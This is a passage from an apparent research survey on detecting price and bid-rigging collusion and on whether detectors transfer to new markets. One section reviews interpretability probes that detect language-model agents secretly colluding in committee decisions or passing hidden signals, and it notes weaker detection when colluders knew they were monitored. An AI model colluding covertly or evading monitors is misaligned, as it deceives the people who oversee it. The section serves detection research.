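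Wrong labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. In the test with eight markets, the graph network flagged 36 of the 143 tenders labelled competitive in the smallest Okinawan class and cleared 76 of the 262 labelled collusive in Swiss market C. Imhof and colleagues think many of these verdicts were correct. Firms may have kept rigging small contracts after the Okinawan investigation, and members of the Swiss cartel sometimes competed when they expected many outsiders. Both explanations are plausible, but if the labels are that unreliable, some verdicts counted as correct must be wrong too.

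Swedish courts found several separate agreements, each limited to certain firms, places or years. But Imhof and colleagues label every tender in two regions from 1995 to 2000 as collusive, and use tenders from northern Sweden between 2002 and 2009 as the competitive cases. A detector that distinguishes the two groups might be responding to differences in region or period rather than to collusion.

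California's 1,245 road tenders can be used to measure false positives, assuming they were competitive. Nobody has uncovered a cartel there, and an earlier statistical test found no collusion. The graph network flagged 78 of the tenders when Imhof and colleagues labelled them competitive and 11 when they labelled them collusive. A tender's label shouldn't affect whether the network flags it, so the gap presumably reflects differences between training runs. Both false-positive rates are low, but an authority couldn't have counted on that, because in the test with 11 markets the rate ranged from zero in the largest Okinawan class to 32 percent in Finland and 61 percent in Swiss market D, which had only 38 competitive tenders.

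### Can the accuracies be compared?

Accuracy depends on the share of test cases that are collusive, which ranges from 22 to 82 percent in the tests below. The table therefore also shows the accuracy of a rule that always gives the more common verdict, and each detector's balanced accuracy. The last column shows what each detector's accuracy would be with the same error rates in a market where 10 percent of cases were collusive.

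| Test | Collusive share | Accuracy | Same verdict for all | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Imhof, Japan to Switzerland | 40% | 85% | 60% | 87% | 80% |
| Huber and Imhof, Switzerland to Japan | 50% | 79% | 50% | 79% | 92% |
| Imhof and colleagues, Finland | 34% | 73% | 66% | 75% | 70% |
| Imhof and colleagues, Sweden | 44% | 71% | 56% | 71% | 72% |
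| Imhof and colleagues, Brazil | 32% | 69% | 68% | 64% | 75% |
| Imhof and colleagues, Ohio milk | 22% | 62% | 78% | 48% | 68% |
| Gomes and colleagues, Japan to Ticino | 82% | 69% | 82% | 78% | 89% |

The ranking of detectors depends on the measure. On the published figures, the detector trained in Japan and tested in Switzerland looks better than the one trained in Switzerland and tested in Japan. If only 10 percent of cases are collusive, the order reverses, because the Swiss-trained detector wrongly flags far fewer competitive cases. In Brazil, the graph network was only one percentage point more accurate than a rule that clears every tender. The network trained in Japan and tested in Ticino was less accurate than a rule that flags everything, because most of the Ticino bids were collusive, but it separated collusive from competitive bidding better than the graph network did in Finland.

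Other common measures have the same weakness. Gomes and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged bids that are collusive with the share of collusive bids caught. A network trained in Brazil had an F1 score of 0.72 in the Swiss cantons of St. Gallen and Graubünden. Flagging every bid there would have scored 0.74, because 59 percent of the bids were collusive. The network's balanced accuracy was 51 percent.

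Hermstrüwer and Imhof's article doesn't report separate error rates for collusive and competitive bids, so their result for Finland can't be converted in the same way. If they used the same Finnish tenders as Imhof and colleagues, labelling every bid competitive would have been right 62 to 69 percent of the time, depending on whether outsiders' bids in rigged tenders count as collusive. Nearly 90 percent is well above that baseline, but the 76 percent from single-tender screens is a much smaller improvement.

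## Do detectors built in simplified markets recognise collusion that emerges from learning agents?

The bid-rigging detectors were built on data from cartels run by people. To test whether a detector also recognises collusion that programs learn by themselves, a researcher could train it on sellers that follow known strategies, such as a scripted grim trigger, and apply it unchanged to sellers that learned by trial and error. None of the studies covered here does this with a trained classifier and pricing agents. Tran and Yu came close. They confirmed that their audit catches a language model told to punish price cuts, then used it on agents that nobody had told to collude. But they couldn't independently verify which of those agents were colluding, so they couldn't calculate an error rate.

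The closest test is in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, a preliminary draft by Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026). They work out what collusion looks like in a market small enough to solve completely, then look for the same signs in programs that learned to set prices in larger markets.

### A market with nine states

The small market is the standard two-seller market with only three prices: 1.473, 1.925 and the midpoint, about 1.70. Each seller remembers both prices from the last period, so there are nine possible states. The strategy graph shows which state follows each of the nine when both sellers' policies are frozen. An auditor can draw it by querying each program for its price in every state, without knowing demand, costs or how the firms trained their programs.

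Three pairs of sellers follow different pricing rules. The competing pair always charges 1.473. The forgiving pair charges 1.925 if both sellers charged 1.925 or both charged 1.473 in the last period, and 1.473 otherwise. After a price cut, both sellers therefore charge 1.473 for one period, which is enough to deter price cuts by sellers with a high discount factor (the weight they put on next period's profit). The grim-trigger pair charges 1.925 only if both sellers charged 1.925 in the last period.

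| | Competing | Forgiving | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attractors | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Price at the main attractor | 1.473 | 1.925 | 1.473 |
| Attractor in-degree | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Average path length | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.88 |
| Basin fraction | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

If a graph has several attractors (final prices or price cycles), Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure only the attractor that the most states lead to, together with those states. The basin fraction is the share of all states in this group, and the average path length is the average number of steps the group's states take to reach the attractor.

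The attractor in-degree counts the states that lead to the attractor in one step, including the attractor itself. (For a cycle, it is the average over the states in the cycle.) Maximum betweenness measures the worst bottleneck on the way there:

$$B_{\max} = \max_{v \notin A}\ \#\{u : \text{the path from } u \text{ to } A \text{ passes through } v\}$$

Here $A$ is the attractor, and each path includes the state where it starts.

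In the competing pair's graph, all nine states lead directly to the state where both charge 1.473. No state lies on another's path, so the maximum betweenness is 1. In the forgiving pair's graph, seven states lead first to that low-price state and then to the one where both charge 1.925. The low-price state is on eight paths, its own and those seven, because it is the punishment that follows every deviation. High betweenness and low in-degree can therefore indicate enforcement.

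### From 101 equilibria to learned policies

The small market has 101 equilibria across all discount factors. The main attractor has the competitive price in 28 of them, the midpoint price in 48 and the monopoly price in 25. Maximum betweenness is 1 in all 28 competitive cases and at least 3 in the others, so a cut-off of 2 would correctly separate the competitive cases from the rest.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn then calculated the same metrics for programs that had learned their policies. They trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners for a million periods each, with 15 prices and therefore 225 states. At the usual discount factor of 0.95, no pair ended at the competitive profit level, so they also trained pairs with discount factors as low as 0.1, which give less weight to future profits.

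They also tested 600 pairs using decentralised Q-learning, in which each program keeps its policy fixed for a batch of periods, here a million, before revising it. These pairs had five prices and 25 states. Finally, they rematched 500 pairs from the runs at 0.95 and pooled them with the 500 original pairs. Rematching breaks collusion because each program has adapted to its original partner.

The table shows how strongly each metric correlates with the profit index in each group.

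| | 101 equilibria | Q-learning | Decentralised Q-learning | Original and rematched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | +0.94 | +0.67 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Attractor in-degree | −0.83 | −0.67 | −0.41 | −0.60 |
| Average path length | +0.87 | +0.57 | +0.55 | +0.18 |
| Basin fraction | +0.83 | +0.14 | +0.56 | +0.38 |
| Number of attractors | −0.75 | −0.13 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Closeness | −0.66 | −0.33 | 0.00 | +0.32 |

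Maximum betweenness and in-degree correlate with the profit index in the expected direction throughout, which is encouraging for metrics that do not use price data. They are still far from precise. In a linear fit, betweenness accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in the profit index (a correlation of 0.67), and in-degree under decentralised Q-learning accounts for 17 percent.

The correlation with closeness, a measure of how few steps the states need to reach the attractor, changes sign in rematched pairs. In all 28 competitive equilibria, every state outside the attractor reaches it in one step, so closeness should be 1, but the published average is 0.72. That value matches a common version of the measure that is lower when fewer states lead to the main attractor. Rematched pairs have more separate attractors because their policies don't fit together, which probably lowers their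 closeness enough to reverse the correlation.

### Where little collusion is learned

Pooling all 1,800 Q-learning pairs could make a metric look better than it is. More patient programs tend to have higher profits, so any metric that changes with the discount factor will correlate with profit, even if it is unrelated to profit among equally patient pairs. The correlations calculated separately at each discount factor avoid this problem.

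| Discount factor | Mean profit index | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | +0.14 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | +0.27 | −0.32 | +0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | +0.48 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | +0.70 | −0.54 | +0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | +0.73 | −0.56 | +0.24 |

Among equally patient pairs at 0.95, betweenness has a higher correlation than in the pooled data. Average path length has a lower correlation among these pairs than its pooled 0.57, so much of that pooled correlation seems to come from differences in patience.

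At a discount factor of 0.1, the correlations almost disappear. Programs that put little weight on future profits have no incentive to learn to punish, so the graphs contain little enforcement to detect. Their mean profit index of 0.20 corresponds to a price of about 1.53, one or two steps on the price grid above the competitive price. Differences between these pairs probably come from chance and the coarse grid.

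This explanation doesn't work for decentralised Q-learning, where betweenness has a correlation of 0.61 even at a discount factor of 0.1. The two grid prices nearest the competitive price are about 1.43 and 1.56, with profit indices of −0.16 and 0.32. Both are competitive outcomes because, with only five prices available, neither seller would gain in a one-period game by changing price alone. The pairs' mean index was −0.03, so they probably split between these two prices. If so, betweenness was distinguishing between two competitive outcomes, and an auditor would be wrong to treat it as a sign of punishment.

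At a discount factor of 0.3, the mean index was 0.32. The published results omit the correlations for this case, presumably because every pair had settled at 1.56, which would leave no variation to explain.

Other changes to the set-up give similar results. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn varied the exploration rate, batch size and discount factor together in 500 further runs of decentralised Q-learning, the correlation was 0.76 for betweenness and −0.64 for in-degree. With 21 prices and twice as much training, Q-learners had a mean profit index of 0.86, and the correlations weakened to 0.60 and −0.35. Eschenbaum and Meylahn attribute the weaker correlations to a lack of competitive pairs for comparison.

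### Price cycles

Each of the 101 equilibria ends at a single pair of equal prices, so the metrics come from a market without price cycles, which learning programs often produce. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, simulated Q-learners that take turns setting prices and grouped the runs by their final prices. Some pairs settled at the monopoly price, some settled at another fixed price, and others cycled through prices that averaged above the competitive level. When both sellers had the same memory, a minority of pairs settled at the monopoly price.

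A cycle lowers the attractor in-degree even without punishment. If all 225 states lead directly to one state, the in-degree is 225. If they all lead directly into a two-state cycle, it is 112.5, whether the prices in the cycle are high or low. Eschenbaum and Meylahn don't report separate correlations for pairs that cycle, so it isn't clear how much this affects their results.

### Punishment that never ends

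The grim-trigger pair in the nine-state example has almost the same metric values as the competing pair, although it can charge 1.925 forever. The metrics do not reflect this because the state where both charge 1.925 is an attractor that no other state leads to.

Of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive, 27 use this kind of permanent punishment, and only one is competitive throughout. The metrics therefore come mostly from comparing collusion that resumes after punishment with collusion that doesn't.

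In the equilibria, a low basin fraction marks a grim trigger, whose high price is cut off from the rest of the graph. The basin fraction transfers badly to Q-learners because competitive ones had only 1.1 attractors on average, which makes their basin fractions about as high as those of collusive ones. The correlation fell from 0.83 in the equilibria to 0.14 in the Q-learners. It rose to 0.38 when the data included rematched pairs, but only because their mismatched policies produced an average of 2.4 attractors. The metric can therefore look useful in both settings for unrelated reasons.

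Eschenbaum and Meylahn also recalculated the metrics for the attractor with the highest price instead of the one reached from the most states. On the 101 equilibria, the correlation for in-degree weakened only from −0.83 to −0.69, but the correlation for betweenness fell from 0.94 to 0.02, so betweenness depends on punishment being temporary.

This may not matter much for Q-learners. In 97.7 percent of the 1,800 runs, the sellers ended up at the attractor that the metrics describe. Calvano and colleagues also observed that grim triggers don't survive random exploration. But a programmer can write a grim trigger in a few lines of code, and a firm that knew about the audit would have a reason to use one.

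### A ranking without a cut-off

A regulator also has to decide how high a value must be to justify an investigation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn acknowledge that they have no cut-off that works across markets, and they report correlations, not error rates or an AUROC.

A single cut-off can't be set on raw betweenness, because its maximum is 8 with nine states and 224 with 225. They therefore also divide betweenness by the number of states outside the attractor that lead to the attractor. Among the equilibria, this share is at most 0.25 in the competitive class and at least 0.375 in the others, so a cut-off of 0.3 would classify all the equilibria correctly by their main price.

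That cut-off is likely to fail on the rematched pairs. Their mean profit index is 0.14, but their betweenness averages 89 out of a possible 224, or about 0.40. The cut-off would flag a pair with the average betweenness even though it prices close to the competitive level. Among the original pairs with a profit index above 0.8, the median betweenness is 223, so a much higher cut-off might separate the two groups. An authority could find that higher cut-off only by testing programs already known to compete or collude.

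Eschenbaum and Meylahn think the rematched pairs inherit their bottlenecks from the collusive policies that make them up, but chance could also produce them. A rough calculation suggests that if each state led to a randomly chosen state, about two fifths of all paths would pass through the largest bottleneck, which is close to the rematched average. Comparing the learned graphs with those of untrained programs, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for the forced-deviation test, would show how much of a high value comes from learning.

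Among the rematched pairs alone, betweenness had almost no correlation with the profit index (0.06), while in-degree had a correlation of −0.46. An auditor examining programs that different firms trained separately should therefore probably give in-degree more weight, even though betweenness has the stronger correlation in every column of the first comparison.

Drawing the graph also quickly becomes impractical. Two sellers with 15 prices and a one-period memory have 225 states, but three sellers with a two-period memory have more than 11 million. Programs that also consider demand or stock have even more. The auditor could query a sample of states but might miss the bottleneck.

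### Looking at the price as well as the shape

An audit can avoid some of these problems by checking the price at each attractor. Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe such an audit from Zhou's *Beyond Price Traces* (2026). It classifies attractors by their price and by how many states lead to them. Zhou also studies ways to remove attractors with supracompetitive prices.

An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes a similar procedure. It scores each attractor by where its average price lies between the competitive price (0) and the monopoly price (1). It then combines the scores above a threshold, weighting each by the share of states that lead to that attractor. If the threshold is 0.3 and only the excess counts, the forgiving pair scores 0.70, because all nine states lead to the monopoly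 price. The grim-trigger pair scores 0.08, because only one of the nine states leads there.

This audit would at least list the grim trigger's high-price attractor at 1.925, which the shape-based metrics do not capture. An auditor should then check which attractor the sellers are using, because the weighted score makes the high-price one look unimportant.

To get this improvement, the auditor needs the competitive and monopoly benchmarks for each new market. A high score is also evidence only about the outcome, so the disclosure suggests optional checks on how the sellers reached it. One is to train the programs again without information about the state of the market. If prices remained high, punishment based on past prices couldn't be the explanation.

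### Probes trained on orders to collude

A language model's responses are partly random, so its behaviour can't be represented by a graph with one arrow per state. But someone who runs the model can examine its internal activations. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that use these activations) on agents told to collude, then tested the probes on different tasks without retraining.

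The training data come from 50 committee decisions in 17 fields. In one decision, four agents discuss which of two patients should receive a liver transplant. In the collusive version, two agents have secret instructions to favour the patient preferred by a hospital donor, and they can plan together privately before the discussion. In the honest version, all four judge the case on its merits. For training, Rose and colleagues kept the 36 collusive runs in which the two agents coordinated.

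The probe uses logistic regression to find a direction $d$ in the activations that separates colluders from honest agents. An agent with activations $z_j$ gets the score $s_j = z_j \cdot d$, and the detector has to decide from the agents' scores whether the group is colluding.

If four agents score 2.1, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the Peak Suspicion method uses the highest score, 2.1. Deception Split subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 1.95 − 0.20 = 1.75. The Asymmetry Probe combines this difference with the mean, range and variance of the scores. Sorted Concatenation applies a second classifier to the activations of all four agents, arranged from most to least suspicious. Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are.

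The new tasks include reviewing code, recommending shares and writing a news story. The table's first four result columns show the AUROC on these tasks for four open models. The last column shows results from a test in which nobody told the agents to collude.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | gpt-oss-20b | No order to collude (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
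| Deception Split | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

On committee decisions from fields left out of training, every method scored at least 0.91 on every model. The new tasks were harder, but most results were well above chance. Rose and colleagues tuned the probe using only the committee decisions, so the tuning didn't inflate the transfer scores. No method was best on all four models, and a user couldn't know in advance which to choose. In another test, where colluders passed hidden signals in casual conversation, the best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00.

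The averages combine scores that differ widely between tasks. On Qwen3-32B, Peak Suspicion scored 1.00 for code review but 0.32 for a software-release pipeline, so it usually rated honest groups there as more suspicious than colluding ones. Each task type had at most six collusive and six honest runs per model, so the scores for individual task types are rough.

A change in group size can also weaken detection. When Rose and colleagues used eight agents instead of four on Qwen3-32B, Deception Split's AUROC on the new tasks fell from 0.88 to between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on how many agents colluded.

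A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most collusive runs when false positives must be rare. On Llama-3.1-70B, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38 percent of the collusive runs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The 38 percent is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, so a 1 percent limit doesn't allow even one false positive. Rose and colleagues also cite a study by Das and colleagues (2026), in which probes trained on the committee decisions still ranked agents well when the colluders knew about the monitoring, but in some cases caught far fewer colluders at a fixed threshold.

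### When nobody gives the order

The last column of the table comes closest to emergent collusion. Its data come from a task designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in which two agents approve or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A software bug limits the length of their messages, so neither can send enough of its work for the other to check. Some agents approve the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive because at least one agent in each had approved work it could not check.

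Peak Suspicion, Deception Split and the Asymmetry Probe did no better than guessing, although on the same model they had scored 0.84 to 0.88 on new tasks with instructed colluders. Sorted Concatenation fell less, from 0.82 to 0.73, and Activation Alignment rose from 0.48 to 0.64.

This suggests that the three weakest methods had learned to recognise something about agents under secret orders. In the training data, every colluder had such orders in its prompt and no honest agent did. Rose and colleagues took precautions, including giving every agent in a run the same final request and checking that a probe couldn't separate two random groups of honest agents. That check makes a general fault in the data less likely, but it can't distinguish the effect of colluding from that of being told to collude.

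The problem may also lie in the labels. An agent that approves work it couldn't check may be helping its partner or may just be careless, and Rose and colleagues say they can't yet tell which. They also counted a round as collusive if only one agent gave such an approval, although their definition of collusion requires at least two agents. What the agents wrote offers little help, since a language model that reviewed the 229 rounds found only two in which an agent had written about colluding.

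In a second test, agents could share a solution on a message board without authorisation. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 for Peak Suspicion to 0.74 for Deception Split, but only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution. The probe also came from a different model with larger activation vectors, which had to be cut down to fit. The results are too uncertain to show which method transfers best.

Rose and colleagues didn't test pricing agents, which differ from the training cases in ways that could affect detection. If both sellers in a two-seller market collude, there is no honest agent to compare them with. Four colluders would pose the same problem, since scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8 would give a Deception Split of only 0.10. Peak Suspicion would still be high with those scores, but the probe might not give colluding sellers high scores. It was trained on committee members that were hiding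 a secret instruction, whereas sellers that have drifted into high prices may have nothing to hide.

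## Which tests reveal that a detector does not fit a market?

Researchers usually find out that a detector fails in a new market by testing it on labelled cases from that market. An authority about to screen the market has few or no such cases, so it needs tests that can signal a likely failure in advance. Most of these tests come from medicine, computer security and other fields, and researchers have applied only some of them to collusion detectors.

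### Hold out whatever will be new

Developers often train a detector on a random part of their data and test it on the rest. Tenders from one cartel can then end up in both parts, as they did in the Ticino test. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) describes the same problem with drone radio recordings that researchers cut into segments. When both parts contain segments of the same recording, the test measures how well a model fits that recording rather than how well it handles a new one.

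*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends deciding first what will be new when the model is in use, and splitting the data accordingly. For a collusion detector, that could be a market, an industry or a learning algorithm. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests classifiers for malicious prompts, the score for data set $i$ is

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

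Here $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is a classifier trained on every data set except $D_i$. The gap between this score and the random-split score measures how much random splits overstate performance. For Huber and Imhof's picture network, the comparable gap was 11.6 percentage points in Japan and 6.2 in Switzerland.

The reliability of a test on held-out markets depends more on the number of markets than on the number of tenders. Imhof and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 84.4 percent across 11 held-out markets with about 3,750 tenders. If every tender were independent evidence, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But accuracy ranged from 69 to 98 percent between markets, so by a rough calculation, accuracy in a twelfth market could be anywhere from about 60 to 100 percent. Even that range holds only if the new market resembles the other 11, eight of which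 are in Switzerland or Okinawa.

The held-out market also shouldn't influence the choice of training settings, as it did in that study. A nested test avoids this. Researchers would set aside one of eight markets, choose the settings by holding out each of the other seven in turn, and only then test on the one set aside. Repeating this for all eight markets with 15 candidate settings takes 8 × (7 × 15 + 1) = 848 training runs, which should be feasible for a two-layer network.

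Researchers have tested detectors on markets, countries and, in the Ohio milk test, an industry left out of the training data. Nobody seems to have trained a collusion classifier on one learning algorithm and tested it on another. Eschenbaum and Meylahn come closest, but they report no error rates.

Holding out known cartels can't show how a detector would handle cartels that leave different traces. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) finds that in the Ticino road cartel, costs strongly predicted the order of the bids and the winner. A test that looks for bids unrelated to costs could therefore miss this cartel, even though the small differences between its bids reveal it.

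### Can a classifier tell the markets apart?

An authority can compare the new market with the training data without knowing who colluded. It labels each case "old" or "new", trains a classifier on some of the cases to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on the rest. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier could not tell the groups apart. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) calls this a classifier two-sample test and lists simpler alternatives, such as a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on one feature at a time.

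If a classifier can tell a new market's tenders from the training tenders, the detector is extrapolating, but it will not necessarily fail. A classifier that knew the number of bids could easily distinguish Okinawan tenders from Swiss ones, which have far fewer bids. Yet Huber and Imhof's network still classified 85 percent of Swiss pictures correctly after training in Okinawa. The classifier would give a similar warning for the Ohio milk tenders, many of which it could also pick out, and there the graph network did fail.

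Such false alarms are common. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing warning methods and one of their own on 14 data sets, including bank records and medical images. In seven of the data sets, the change in the data hardly reduced the model's accuracy, or even improved it. One method that compares only the inputs raised an alarm every time in five of these seven, including one where the model was 9.4 percentage points more accurate on the new data than on the old.

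A more targeted test trains a second model to contradict the detector on cases from the new market while agreeing with it on the old cases. If this is much easier than contradicting it on other old cases, the training data don't determine the right verdicts in the new market. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) improves the training formula for this test and gets better results on heart-disease records.

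Nguyen and colleagues adapted the idea to large pre-trained models for tabular data. The better of their two versions detected at least 99 percent of harmful changes in six of seven data sets and 71 percent in the seventh. It also raised an alarm every time in two of the harmless cases. They tested batches of 128 observations, more than the 100 tenders in the entire Brazilian cartel data set.

Nobody seems to have tried either kind of test on a collusion detector. Neither can be relied on to find a concept shift.

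### Does each feature keep its sign?

If steady prices indicate collusion in one market and competition in another, a detector built on the first market will do worse in the second if it relies on steady prices than if it ignores them. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates such a reversal. One of a model's two features moved with the outcome in training and against it in the test. The model's squared error was about 18 times as large in the test as in training, and more training data didn't help.

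An auditor checks for reversals by comparing each feature's typical value in collusive and competitive cases, market by market. Imhof and colleagues found that bid rigging had a similar effect in every cartel market except Ohio milk, but some screens are less consistent than others in their published statistics. Each cell below gives the value for rigged tenders first and for competitive tenders second.

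| Screen | Swiss A | Swiss B | Swiss C | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation, median | 0.046 / 0.065 | 0.023 / 0.078 | 0.060 / 0.099 | 0.061 / 0.161 |
| Relative distance, median | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.97 / 0.82 | 1.20 / 0.58 | 1.38 / 0.61 |
| Relative distance, mean | 1.14 / 1.48 | 2.18 / 3.10 | 2.38 / 2.64 | 7.53 / 0.88 |
| Kurtosis, median | −0.43 / −0.67 | 0.28 / −1.50 | −0.81 / −0.70 | −1.50 / −0.64 |

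In all four markets, rigged tenders have a lower coefficient of variation and a higher median relative distance than competitive ones. Their mean relative distance, however, is lower in the three Swiss markets, because a few competitive tenders with nearly identical losing bids have very large values, up to 270 in Swiss market C, which raise the competitive mean.

Kurtosis does reverse between markets, as it is much higher for rigged tenders than for competitive ones in Swiss market B and lower in Brazil. The number of bids may explain this better than collusion, because under a common formula any three bids have a kurtosis of −1.5, however far apart they are. Rigged tenders had more bids than competitive ones in Swiss market B (4.8 against 3.7 on average) and fewer in Brazil (4.4 against 7.9). An auditor should therefore repeat the check among tenders with the same number of bids.

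The check is also useful for pricing programs, since the closeness measure in strategy graphs changes sign when Eschenbaum and Meylahn include rematched sellers. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes a ratio for such comparisons. It measures how much a model's reliance on a feature varies between environments, relative to the average reliance. Within a single environment, a stable feature and an unstable one can look equally important.

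A feature can pass this check and still mislead if its normal level differs between markets, as that of the coefficient of variation does between Brazil and Swiss market A. The check also requires labelled cases, so an authority that has none in the new market can only find out which features were stable in other markets.

### Markets that cannot collude

One test is to run the detector on sellers that can't be colluding. If it flags them, it must be responding to something else. Tran and Yu's placebo agents can be used for this test with language models. Imhof and colleagues used California's road tenders, although these are only presumed to be competitive.

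A lone seller is a stricter control because it has nobody to collude with. If only one of the two products in the standard market existed, its seller would charge about 1.80. On the scale for two sellers, this is a price index of 0.73, so a detector that looked only at the price level would probably flag it. For a similar control in a real market, an authority could run its detector on German petrol stations that use pricing software but have no local competitors. If the detector flagged many of them, it would probably be detecting the software rather than collusion.

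The number of control markets limits how precisely the test can measure a detector's false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of 30 independent control markets, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Confirming that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 such markets with no flags. California's 1,245 tenders come from one market, so they reveal little about how the rate varies between markets.

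A detector that never flags anything would pass this test, so the auditor also needs to try it on sellers known to collude, such as programs with a scripted punishment.

### Change one condition at a time

In a simulation, an auditor can change one condition and see whether the detector's verdict changes for the wrong reason. For example, the perch screen flags a market when the coefficient of variation of its price is below 0.058. To test it, the auditor can make both sellers' costs in the standard market alternate between two values and have the sellers charge either the competitive or the monopoly price for the current cost. The table shows the resulting coefficient of variation of the price.

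| Unit cost | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 1.05 | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| 0.90 and 1.10 | 0.062 | 0.014 |

The screen correctly classifies both pairs of sellers only when costs alternate between 0.90 and 1.10. With steadier costs, it also flags the competing sellers. A rule that flags a market when prices vary less than 0.4 times as much as costs would be right in both cases where costs change.

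A detector built only on the bottom row could have learned either rule, because both fit that data. The two rules classify the competing sellers differently when costs alternate between 0.95 and 1.05. Training a second model to contradict the detector could reveal this kind of ambiguity, even if nobody knew which sellers were competing.

Demand needs similar treatment. Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues both kept demand fixed in their main experiments, so a detector trained only on those would have no examples of price changes caused by demand shocks. Both also ran variants with random demand, so Wu and Zeevi's criticism that earlier simulations left out demand noise is a little too broad.

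When the number of sellers changes, the auditor has to check the labels as well as the detector. If all four sellers in Lee's market charged 2.70, about twice the competitive price, the profit index would be about 0.01, and labeling by profit would classify this as competition. Lee therefore puts a run in a separate category if its average price is more than 0.3 above the monopoly price, and does the same if the average is below 0.95, which is less than cost.

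The easiest test is to change the currency unit, which Tran and Yu did with pricing agents and which also works on detectors. Multiplying all prices by ten leaves a coefficient of variation the same but changes the size of a bid, which Gomes and colleagues used as an input to their networks.

These tests cover only the conditions the auditor thinks to change. For example, Wallimann and colleagues' simulation left out how a real cartel responds to outsiders.

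### Reset the cut-off

A detector can rank markets well in a new country and still flag far too many of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and a detector catches 85 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the competitive ones. It raises about 108 flags, of which only 8 or 9 are right. If the false-positive rate rose to 32 percent, as it did for the graph network in Finland, it would raise about 325 flags, and still only 8 or 9 would be right.

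Imhof and colleagues' results suggest that the cut-off was part of the problem. In Finland, the network had a fairly good AUROC of 0.85 despite its many false positives. In Swiss market A, the AUROC was 0.98, but the network missed 19 percent of rigged tenders while flagging only 1 percent of competitive ones. A lower cut-off there would probably have caught more rigged tenders with few extra false positives.

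An authority can set the cut-off for a chosen false-positive rate $\alpha$ if it has detector scores for $n$ competitive markets. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which deals with manipulated inputs to image classifiers, gives the standard rule:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \text{cut-off} = S_{(k)}$$

Here $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest score, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 competitive markets and a target of 5 percent, $k$ is 95, so the authority flags a new market if its score is above the 95th lowest. The authority needs at least 19 competitive markets for a 5 percent target and 99 for a 1 percent target.

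The rule holds on average when the new competitive markets come from the same population as the old ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls it "calibration transfer" when a cut-off keeps its false-positive rate on a different population, and warns against assuming it.

Some cut-offs work better than others on new data. In *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, cut-offs for limiting omissions had a generous safety margin and stayed within the 15 percent error limit in 19 of 20 moves between data sets. The exception reached 15.5 percent. In *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026), which sorts software test failures, the penalty for wrong decisions was 765 on later data from the original setting and 1,225 on a different workload with the same cut-off. The average error in the predicted probabilities was practically the same in both,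 so monitoring that error alone would not have revealed the problem.

Collusion researchers often report error rates for new markets, but resetting the cut-off requires cases that are known to be competitive. Suppose an authority aims for a 5 percent false-positive rate and sets the cut-off using 99 markets it believes are competitive, but the three with the highest scores contain undiscovered cartels. Only one of the 96 truly competitive markets then scores above the cut-off. The false-positive rate is therefore closer to 1 percent than 5, and the authority misses more cartels than it would with the cut-off it intended to set.

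### Honest bidders move together

Statistical theory can't replace these competitive cases, because it often assumes that honest sellers act independently. In a July 2026 paper, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this assumption on 77,684 bids by 39 bidders competing over 24 days to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Xu and colleagues removed the part of each bid that public information could explain, then measured the correlation between the remainders for each pair of bidders.

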